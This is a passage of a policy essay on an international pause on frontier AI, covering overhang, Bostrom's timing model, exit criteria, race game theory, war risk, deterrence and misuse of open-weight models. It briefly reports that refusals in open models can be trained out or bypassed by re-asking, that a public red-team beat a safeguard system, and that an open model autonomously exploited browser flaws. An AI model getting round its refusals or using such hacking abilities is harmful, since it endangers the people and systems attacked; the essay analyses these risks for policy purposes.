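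Recognising the right moment to stop would be difficult. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that stopping would be harder by then. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby intensely to keep going. AI that could help with safety could also help a secret project build stronger AI. AI might also have changed society so much that earlier plans no longer made sense. But Dickens thinks widespread job losses might create enough public anger to make a pause easier.

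Belrose's argument is weaker now than it was in 2023 because researchers have far more capable models to study. Anthropic and OpenAI also reportedly have unreleased models that are difficult to contain. MIRI's draft treaty would halt new training but leave researchers some of these models. Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments would also be legal under its compute limits, since half an hour on one chip uses about a five-thousandth of the computation the draft allows without permission.

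Researchers can't be sure that an alignment method that works on today's models will work on one clever enough to see through it, and they can't test that without building such a model. A pause could leave them with better methods and tests, but probably not certainty, which is a good reason to raise the limit in small steps afterwards.

### Objections to pausing

A pause might only delay progress, which would then come all at once. *Pause For Thought* explains that chips could keep improving while companies weren't allowed to train large models. When the pause ended, companies would use all the accumulated hardware, and the world would lose the chance to find problems in weaker systems first. Better algorithms would add to this "overhang".

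The size of the jump depends on what the regime restricts. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run after ten years would achieve as much as one 59,000 times larger at the start. If a research ban cut the rate to 1.5-fold a year, it would achieve as much as one 58 times larger. Members could then raise the compute limit gradually, spreading that 58-fold gain over about four years at the old threefold pace. If the regime collapsed, nobody would manage the increase, and the risk could be higher than before the pause. Overhang is therefore a much stronger objection to a fragile pause than to one that ends as planned.

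Belrose also worried that a pause would help the least careful developers. She expected them to move to countries that hadn't paused, or to stay at home and secretly use computers abroad. That is a serious problem for a company or country that stops alone, but much less of one if the treaty covers everyone who could catch up. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to slow down, because that needs no new bureaucracy and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks any such lead is only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

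The time could also be wasted. The open letter that prompted the 2023 debate asked for a six-month pause, but most participants in the debate thought companies would need longer than that to prepare their next big models anyway. Belrose expected safety researchers to spend much of a longer pause waiting for government approval. Bostrom fears that people who experience a pointless early pause will refuse a useful one later. Governments could help by funding safety research and approving it quickly, but they would still have to decide which research counts as safety research.

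Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry, that a pause might never end. He pointed out that supposedly temporary limits on nuclear tests and genetic engineering had become permanent, and that strict regulators had almost stopped construction of American nuclear plants for decades. David Manheim doubted that governments would keep an AI ban that everyone agreed had become irrelevant. Bostrom suggested that a pause could still go on indefinitely, because if the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait another few decades, each generation of leaders may find its own reason for delay.

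An endless pause could be dangerous too. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he put the chance that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century at over 50%. Both figures are personal guesses, and the second includes decline, which is much milder than extinction. He also doubted that a pause could last that long, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would eventually let people train advanced AI on a laptop. Early collapse and endless duration can't both be very likely, so critics who object to the regime on both grounds should say which they expect.

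### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom's main argument is that delaying superintelligence also leads to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it arrives safely. If it kills everyone with probability x, building it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as:

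(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on radical life extension. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

This model only compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When waiting makes it safer, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

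Here p is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), and m₀ and m₁ are annual death rates before and after superintelligence. Bostrom's results include the following:

| Annual fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
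| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects steady progress should therefore favour a pause of almost a decade. When Bostrom adds his safety windfall, the best strategy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means hurrying towards human-level AI and then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

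The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. For a life expectancy of 40 years, it assumes that 2.5% of people of every age die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population each year. At that rate, the best delay in the 50% example rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The right figure is somewhere in between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older.

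Counting lives rather than years of life gives a simpler test. A one-year delay loses at most about 62 million lives, so it saves lives overall if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to cut the risk by about 7.5 points, which seems achievable if the risk is now 50% but impossible if it is 5%.

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. If future generations matter too, extinction is far worse than a delay, which can justify much longer pauses. Even then, some risk may be worth taking, since waiting has its own dangers. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept a higher one.

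The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent". Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and in the version posted online he stresses that the best timeline also depends on factors he left out. Bostrom's argument is most useful as a warning against waiting for perfect safety. Once research has cut the risk to a few percent and progress has slowed, another decade of delay could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

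### Deciding when to end a pause

An exit condition is an event or finding that would lead members to relax or end the restrictions. Treaties offer little guidance on how to write one. Finke surveyed major agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending once it had achieved its goal. Their exit terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

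Finke graded the options by how accurately they track the danger, how easy they are to verify, how much freedom they leave governments, and how well they have worked before. He considers accuracy the most important.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
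| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

He also considers a global AI project, which could take over development when the ban ends.

A fixed-term pause is easy to understand, but it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has solved alignment. Companies that expected it to expire would spend the last years preparing to restart. An absence of incidents would be weak evidence that ending the pause was safe, because the restrictions might have prevented them. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an incident deliberately.

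The most accurate option is to wait for evidence that AI is safe, perhaps as judged by a council of experts. Scher and colleagues would require an established consensus that alignment methods work. Finke mentions more specific tests, such as mathematical proofs that an AI meets safety requirements, or a complete explanation of its outputs in concepts that people can understand. Another possible test is whether skilled attackers can trick a model into producing harmful content. He describes one system that nobody defeated on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of testing. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat it on all ten within five days.

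Expert consensus may also be hard to reach. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Even after discussion, they agreed only 68% of the time on the preferences they felt strongly about. Judging whether a superintelligence would be safe is presumably harder than comparing two research proposals. Governments might also reject the experts' verdict if they cared more about unemployment or military power than about takeover.

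Since nobody can write good exit criteria yet, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose them. The criteria would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and dangerous changes in society, and the members would have to accept them. If the members hadn't settled on criteria by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The ozone treaties similarly started with research and left limits for later, but Finke would impose the limits immediately and leave only the exit criteria for later.

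This plan works poorly if the members still disagree. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, it is still 30% after five years and 24% after seven. If the agreement lapsed then, companies could resume despite that risk. The limits could instead stay until members agree to relax them, but then any member could prolong the pause indefinitely. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members decide. That would stop minor members from blocking an end to the pause, but the group would almost certainly have to include both the United States and China.

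## Arms races and war between states

A race to build superintelligence rewards developers for skipping safety work, and it gives a state that is falling behind a reason to attack the leader. A regime that stopped the race would reduce both dangers. But it wouldn't make rivals trust each other, and enforcing it could cause new conflicts.

### Why racing teams skimp on safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success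 is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is more dangerous if it does. These effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at full safety (s = 1) if µ/(en) is above 1. Below full safety, doubling either the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) halves the safety they choose.

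If everyone knows everyone's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but its safety can't exceed its lead in skill over the runner-up, divided by e. If it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. Two teams that know they are equally skilled therefore take no precautions.

The table applies the formulas to µ = 2, where the range of possible skill is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

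| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

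Treaty inspections create a problem because they show rivals how close they are. This does no harm while nobody is racing, but if the treaty collapsed, two states that had stayed level would start racing in the most dangerous position in the model. Secrecy also causes problems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. A high risk rules out endless racing, but hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back.

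People also seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and players responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that states that are behind need as much attention as the leader.

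### When restraint pays

A two-player example shows why governments might race even if both would prefer to stop. Each number is what a government gets from its choice.

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning looks safe | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if the system may destroy its builder | 2 | 1 |

If winning looks safe, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

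If the system may destroy its builder, racing alone is worth only 2, and each government prefers restraint as long as the other does the same. This makes the game a stag hunt. If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, the expected value of restraint is 3p and that of racing is 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above 50%.

This works only if both governments see the danger. If one still thinks winning alone is worth 4, it will race whatever the other does, and the other will race too because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Each must also know that the other sees the danger, or p will stay low.

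Fear of catastrophe alone doesn't stop a government from racing if it expects its rival to race anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that waits is safe because its rival fears retaliation. In an AI race, a state that waits may end up under its rival's control if the rival succeeds, and it suffers the same catastrophe if the rival fails.

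Verification can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability d, early enough for the other side to start racing too, so that both get 1. Cheating on a rival that keeps its word is then worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than 3 once d is above a third. The honest side gets d on average instead of 0. Restraint pays if:

p ≥ (1 − d) / 2d

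If the chance of detecting cheating is 50%, a government must be 50% confident that its rival will cooperate before cooperating itself, as in the stag hunt. If the chance is 80%, 12.5% confidence is enough. Detection helps only if it comes early enough for the government to respond.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model in which one state may be ahead and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If states are nearly level and don't think losing control would be very bad, both race. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause even without trusting each other. In between, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

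In this model, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when there is more doubt that superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing because experts and the public are becoming more worried. However, their model depends on what the two governments believe, and polls are only indirect evidence of that.

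### From a race to a war

Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to an AI race. A state might bomb a rival's data centres, sabotage its software or assassinate its researchers to stop it from getting too far ahead. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong.

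James Fearon, another contributor, thinks people overstate what the winner of an AI race could do. To disarm a nuclear power in one strike, an attacker would have to get thousands of steps right without testing the whole plan. The defender could use decoys, hide weapons or disconnect its systems from outside networks. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, the United States or China could lose the AI race without becoming easy to conquer.

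*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a possible future that would test this view. In it, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast by 2030, so a century of progress arrives by 2040. Missile submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, but one designed today might not stay hidden for its whole planned life. Fearon expects states to adapt, and mentions a colleague's suggestion that they could station submarines in lakes such as Superior and Baikal. But adapting takes time, and he accepts that mutual fear during a crisis could tempt a state to strike first.

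Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. A halt lasting decades would prolong that period. But the inspections that come with a halt would reduce the ambiguity, and a fast race would leave governments little time to correct their mistakes.

### What a working regime leaves in place

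MIRI's draft treaty doesn't stop armed forces from using existing models or developing AI for narrow tasks. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that AI would favour defenders overall because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross territory. The treaty might also allow research on finding submarines if it didn't advance general capabilities.

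Separate limits on military AI would be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often practically identical, so inspectors would have to look at economic and military secrets to tell them apart. A limit on training avoids this problem because it applies to both, but it doesn't control how armies use the AI that remains legal. Scher and colleagues would allow less invasive monitoring of military and intelligence data centres. That would make the treaty easier to accept, but those sites would be obvious places to cheat.

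Another problem is breakout time, or how long a state would need to build forbidden AI after abandoning the rules. The draft lets countries keep their chips and make more, as long as inspectors can monitor them. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, a country that expelled inspectors from sites with a million H100s could complete a training run 1,000 times larger than the cap in 12 days. It would probably need several runs and new research to reach superintelligence, but its rival would still have little time to react.

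Both sides would therefore want a large legal stock of chips as insurance, and each would feel threatened by the other's stock. Destroying the chips would lengthen the breakout time, but Scher and colleagues aren't convinced this is worth the loss of useful AI. Equal limits on how many chips each side may own would be a reasonable compromise.

Even without any cheating, states would suspect each other. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state cheats in one year out of 20, and its rival's intelligence agencies raise an alarm in 80% of the years with cheating and 10% of the years without it. About 70% of the alarms would be false. When cheating is rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if intelligence is fairly good.

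If the treaty had an end date, the final years could be especially tense. Each side would know that the other could legally race once the treaty expired, and would gain by starting slightly early. Its rival would expect this and want to start earlier still. A state that expected to lose the race might attack before it began. An open-ended treaty would avoid a fixed date, but a state that gave notice of withdrawal would create much the same situation.

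### Could enforcement start a war?

The draft allows force as a last resort if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to. The attacker must publicly explain the attack's purpose, its targets and when it will stop, and may not use it to seize territory or change a government. These limits are sensible, but if most alarms are false, some attacks made in good faith might still hit countries that had done nothing wrong.

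States would also have reasons to attack preventively if there were no treaty. A treaty could make attacks less likely by defining violations in advance and catching them early. If inspectors find a training run slightly above the cap, governments should have time to negotiate, whereas a government that thinks its rival is weeks away from superintelligence does not.

But the treaty would also create new reasons to attack. Nobody would bomb a data centre today for training a model with slightly more than 10^24 operations, but the draft would forbid that training run, and a rival could cite it as evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Weaker countries would be in the most danger because threats against them are credible. A strike on one could also draw in a powerful ally. Between great powers, Mueller expects major wars to remain the easiest to deter. Small attacks that a government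 can deny are harder to deter and can escalate.

A regime that both superpowers wanted would probably lower the overall risk of war, because it would remove the strongest motive for a preventive strike. If one of them joined reluctantly and kept obstructing inspectors, the regime could easily raise the risk.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. If every state expects its rivals to wreck such a project, none has much reason to start one. The three also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer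 people.

The plan needs a line that rivals can see each other cross. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as an example. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes dangerously late, and that developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic suggests that this gradual advance toward the line has begun.

Sabotage may also be too weak. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and a developer whose training run is sabotaged can restart from a saved copy. MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which delayed both countries without stopping either. If sabotage only causes delays, a state may have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes war more likely. *Against racing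 to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), similarly warns that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

MAIM also depends on good intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American officials might mistake for a bid for superintelligence. They could also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in January 2025. Each side might then decide to attack first.

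AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to such critics, argues that the tension comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a good answer to people who would rather race, but not to people who want a treaty, because a treaty that stopped anyone from building superintelligence would also remove this source of tension.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, because rivals can monitor those activities. This would closely resemble MIRI's draft treaty, which also relies on threats of sabotage as a last resort. The treaty adds inspectors and agreed definitions, so governments would have to guess less. But MAIM doesn't require a signed agreement, so states could fall back on it if negotiations failed.

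### How much of the war risk remains

A working regime would largely prevent wars over who builds superintelligence first. It would do little to prevent a war over Taiwan, including one in which both sides used AI that the treaty allowed. It would also add some risk of conflict over alleged cheating.

Which of these matters most depends largely on whether nuclear weapons would protect the loser of an AI race, as Fearon argues. If they would, the race gives states less reason to fight than many people think, and a regime would help mainly by calming exaggerated fears. If AI could overcome nuclear weapons, the race is probably the main danger, and a regime would remove most of that danger while it lasted. But if the regime collapsed while both sides still had large stocks of chips, the danger could return within weeks.

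## Misuse of models that have already spread

A treaty that stopped every large training run would not delete the models people have already downloaded. Governments can prevent AI takeover by making sure nobody builds an AI capable of it, but they can't prevent AI-assisted hacking the same way, because criminals already have AI that can hack.

Under the draft treaty, people could still misuse open-weight models that are already public, closed models with stolen or leaked weights, and new models trained below the limit.

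### Why nobody can recall a public model

A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently. Anyone can copy the files, pass them on and run them in private. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but users can often train the refusals out. Sometimes asking again a few times is enough, as AISI's testers found when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks.

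Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, so their draft instead tries to prevent large modifications by capping further training at 10^23 FLOP. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. Training needs roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Retraining a model with 55 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or about one three-thousandth of what the draft allows without permission.

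The cap on larger modifications is still worth having, because further training can make an old model much more dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December 2026, is Kimi K3 with a lot more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It did far better than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test. But the cap would be hard to enforce on small clusters. Inspectors would not visit a cluster of sixteen H100s, which could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

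### How close public models are to the frontier

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

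Public models are further behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.3 scored 160, GPT-5.5, which came out in April, scored 162, and the best closed models in October scored 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Moonshot hadn't yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may be smaller now.

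Earlier in 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in 2025. One of its tests simulates a break-in at a company with about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, got as far as a closed model released less than seven months before it. The simulated company had nobody defending its network, so a real one would be harder to attack.

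AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get anything similar without safeguards. At the moment, attackers eventually catch up with each closed model. If a treaty stopped training, the gap could become permanent, and defenders would keep their advantage as long as the stronger models stayed closed.

Preventing more models from spreading would require more than a training cap. A company that can't train new models might publish an old one. Closed weights would also become more valuable to thieves, because nobody could legally train a better model to replace them. Someone who stole one of Anthropic's or OpenAI's unreleased models could have a model well beyond anything available to the public.

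### Removing hacking material from Kimi

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers before publishing it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during its later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

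Moonshot then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed flaws, in software such as the Linux kernel, into working attacks within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

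Removing the material raised the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about four in five tasks. Hackers who found the released version too weak could try training the missing material back in, or download DeepSeek's model instead.

*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That rule keeps open-weight models behind the best closed ones, but it lets them become more dangerous whenever the closed ones do. If a treaty froze the frontier, the same rule would put a fixed limit on how dangerous open-weight models could become.

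In August, Z.ai was restricting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described the model as widely available.

### Running a trillion-parameter model on legal hardware

The draft treaty limits the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Without monitoring, a cluster may have at most 1,280 GB of memory, the total for sixteen H100s with 80 GB each.

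A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, takes up 500 GB. Sixteen H100s could hold two copies and still have 280 GB left for the text they were working on. The same calculation for real models uses parameter counts from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Willison (2026) and Raschka:

| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | Share of the unmonitored limit |
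|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 350 GB | 27% |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 109% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly too big, but its owner could store it at 3 bits per parameter, which would shrink it to 1,050 GB but make it somewhat less accurate. The owner could also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory, which is slower but doesn't count towards the limit.

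Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to 8 H100s. Those would have 640 GB of memory, still enough for GLM-5.3 or Ergo. A limit of 4 H100s would exclude both models at 4-bit precision, but it would affect many more legitimate owners and make inspectors' work even harder.

Most criminals couldn't afford sixteen H100s and would probably rent chips instead. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated break-in cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The draft would put large rented clusters under monitoring, but inspectors looking for forbidden training wouldn't necessarily notice a customer using an old model to attack a hospital.

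The chip limit restricts how much an attacker can do at once, because a small private cluster can run only a few copies of a large model. An attack on thousands of targets might need far more hardware, but a few copies are enough for many crimes.

### What attackers can already do

Developers often publish a software fix before it reaches users, which gives attackers time to find and exploit the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. In an isolated test, the model turned published fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues report that it did this without human help, and that the resulting web pages could steal files from a visitor's computer. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

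People are also using open models in real attacks. Axios reports that researchers at Dream, a cybersecurity company, found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recounts that companies disclosed so many critical software flaws in October that people began to call the month "Black October". He describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

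None of this comes close to killing or disempowering very many people, but it shows that ordinary criminals can now get AI with serious offensive abilities, and that a treaty signed today would not take it away from them.

### What a capability ceiling would do

A halt would stop the tools available to attackers from improving much further. It would also give defenders time to prepare for a threat that was no longer changing every few months.

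In a made-up example, each month better AI exposes 100 serious flaws in existing software, new software adds 30, and defenders fix 110. The backlog grows by 20 a month, or 240 in a year. If AI stopped improving, existing models would eventually find all the flaws they can detect in existing software. After that, only the 30 flaws from new software would be added each month, and defenders could clear the year's backlog in three months.

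The threat could still grow. The draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Bogaart and colleagues think better prompting might be enough to get GLM-5.3 past Chrome's defences. Attackers could also build better software around old models and share it.

New models below the training limit would add little to the danger at first, because existing public models are much stronger. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could produce an equally capable model about 15 months after the treaty began. If a research ban slowed improvement to 1.5-fold a year, this would take almost three and a half years.

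Forecasts of cybercrime give a rough idea of how much a ceiling might help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts predicted the losses that Americans would report to the FBI. Reported losses were about $21 billion in 2025. The median forecast for 2031 was $70 billion with rapid AI progress and $46 billion with slow progress, which is about a third lower but still more than double the 2025 level.

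A halt might do better than slow progress. But many respondents expected AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scam messages, to drive much of the increase. Existing models are already good at this, so a scammer doesn't need a smarter one to imitate somebody's grandson, and software companies can't release a patch that stops people from being fooled.

### Whether defence catches up

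Lambert is fairly optimistic about software. He expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to eventually level off and sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help too, because organisations can use them to check old software that nobody has looked at in years.

Scher and colleagues are less hopeful. They write that attackers would probably be ahead for a while, even if defenders could eventually secure all important software. They also expect AI to help create some technologies that are cheap to attack with and nearly impossible to defend against.

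A halt is a good answer to misuse that defenders can learn to stop, because it would let them catch up before anyone released a more capable model. It couldn't undo attacks that happened in the meantime. It also wouldn't help against a weapon that has no good defence, if public models can already help somebody make one.

Biological weapons are the most worrying possibility. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but protecting people from a pathogen takes longer, because even a vaccine designed quickly has to be tested and manufactured. But an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice from a model, which gives governments other chances to intervene.

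The hacking results don't measure how dangerous public models are in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought infrastructure failures and cyberattacks were the most likely causes of a major AI-driven harm event, and ranked deliberate weaponisation by people lower. But the survey counted any event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, so weaponisation could still be the cause most likely to kill millions.

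If public models can't yet give much help with a biological weapon, a halt could prevent a great deal of harm by keeping it that way, but if they already can, it would come too late for the main danger. The draft also leaves a gap, because it encourages AI research on drug discovery and can exempt medical projects from its training limits. Some of those specialised tools might also help people design harmful substances, so officials would need to check them for misuse before granting an exemption.

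### Extra rules against misuse

Scher and colleagues suggest that strong controls on misuse could be one of the conditions for ending the halt. Governments should adopt some of them at the beginning, because the models that need controlling already exist. The main options would work very differently against the three sources of models:

| Rule | Models already public | Closed models | New models below the limit |
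|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the release of weights | No effect | Stops companies publishing them | Stops developers publishing dangerous ones |
| Protect weights from theft | No effect | Makes theft harder | Helps if the weights aren't public |
| Screen how people use models | Works only on monitored or rented chips | Works until somebody steals the weights | Works only where a provider controls access |
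| Screen orders for DNA | Works | Works | Works |

Restricting releases would be most useful immediately before or after a treaty, while the weights of the best closed models are still unpublished. Regulators could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed before publishing it, since some users will remove them anyway. Maier suggests asking other developers for a with-and-without comparison like the one Moonshot published. But open-weight models also let hospitals keep data private and safety researchers study models directly, so a rule based on dangerous abilities would be better than a ban on all releases.

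China has proposed a narrower rule. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* describes draft export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Such a rule is easier to agree on than a limit on general-purpose models, but it may not cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, still solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks after the company removed the security material.

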